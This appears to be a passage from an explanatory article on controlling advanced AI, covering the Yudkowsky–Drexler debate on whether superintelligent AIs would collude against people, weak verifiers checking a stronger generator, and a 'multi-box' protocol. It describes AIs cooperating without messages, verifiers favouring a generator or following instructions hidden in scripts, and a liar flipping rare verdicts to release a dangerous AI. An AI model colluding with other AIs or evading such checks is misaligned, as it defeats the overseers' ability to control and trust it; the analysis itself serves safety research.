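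Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, rejected this approach in an online exchange with Drexler. He considers it hubris to expect people to stop twenty AIs far smarter than they are from cooperating if all twenty would do better that way than by betraying one another. The AIs wouldn't need to like one another or want the same things. Suppose each of two AIs values control of the future at 1 and being switched off at 0. Getting rid of people and tossing a coin for control is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer that to being switched off. They would have nothing to gain from such a bargain only if their goals were exact opposites, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build AIs that precisely.

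Yudkowsky's strongest point is that such AIs might not need to communicate to cooperate. If each can predict how the others reason, it can choose to cooperate with those that would do the same. Restricting communication between the AIs and starting each one from a fresh state don't prevent this, because it requires no messages.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach should take something like a theorem, not just general remarks about smart entities. Drexler also objected to picturing every capable system as a mind with plans for the future, since a system can be extremely good at a limited task without such plans. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way and accepted that some possible set of superintelligences would betray one another, but doubted that current training methods could find such a set.

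### Does it help that the verifiers are weaker?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AIs that can predict one another. A generator might predict a weak verifier quite well, but the verifier can't predict what a much stronger AI would do after getting its help, so it would have no good reason to expect anything in return. Yudkowsky also allowed that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would matter. In this design, weak verifiers can be useful because they only have to judge the difficult work, which the strong generator does.

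Using weaker verifiers therefore makes a negotiated agreement with the generator less likely, which is an advantage over a panel of equally powerful AIs. But a weak verifier could still help the generator by accepting a bad argument or following an instruction hidden in a script. If the verifier is a smaller model from the generator's family, it might also have picked up the same preferences in training, and so could favour the generator without any agreement.

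Operators can test a weak verifier for this more easily than a strong one. They can submit harmful scripts with notes that offer the verifier something, threaten it or claim to come from a copy of itself, then compare its verdicts with those it gives on the same scripts without the notes. A very capable verifier might recognise the test and behave well only while being tested. A weak one is less likely to do so, though nobody can be sure it won't.

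### Superintelligences that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes almost the opposite arrangement. Several very different superintelligences are isolated in "boxes" and gradually modify themselves. People take no part in the process. When an AI believes it is aligned, meaning it has the values people want, it submits a proof, and the others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts. AIs gain reputation for correct judgements, and the system destroys any AI caught hiding messages. A high-reputation AI can leave its box if several other high-reputation AIs accept its proof.

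Nobody in this scheme knows which judgements are correct, so the system treats the largest group of AIs that usually agree as correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students all claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, honest students will agree and liars probably won't.

Negozio proves that the method picks out exactly the honest AIs with a probability of at least

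1 − n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²),

where n is the number of AIs, m is the number of items they have all judged, and γ is a margin of error. With ten AIs, 500 items and a margin of 0.1, this is 99.6%.

The proof assumes that a dishonest AI agrees with any other AI exactly half the time, but a clever liar would agree more often. Two honest AIs that are each wrong 10% of the time agree on 82% of items. An AI that is otherwise just as accurate, but deliberately reverses its verdict on one item in a hundred, would agree with them on 81.4%. The system would count it as honest, and that one item could be a proof whose approval releases a dangerous AI.

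Agreement is also weaker evidence of truth than the tyre story suggests. In Kohli's test, when nine models that hadn't conferred all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. An AI could also read a hidden message meant for it and keep quiet, although Negozio argues that a message nobody detects is a message nobody received. The proposal leaves open how to build the boxes or make the AIs different enough, and Negozio acknowledges that keeping many superintelligences raises the chance that one escapes.

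People can test weak verifiers on scripts with known faults, so the backup company avoids the hardest part of this problem, which is inferring which verifiers are honest from which ones agree with each other. The company can keep submitting such scripts after the system goes into use, and replace any verifier whose miss rate starts to rise.
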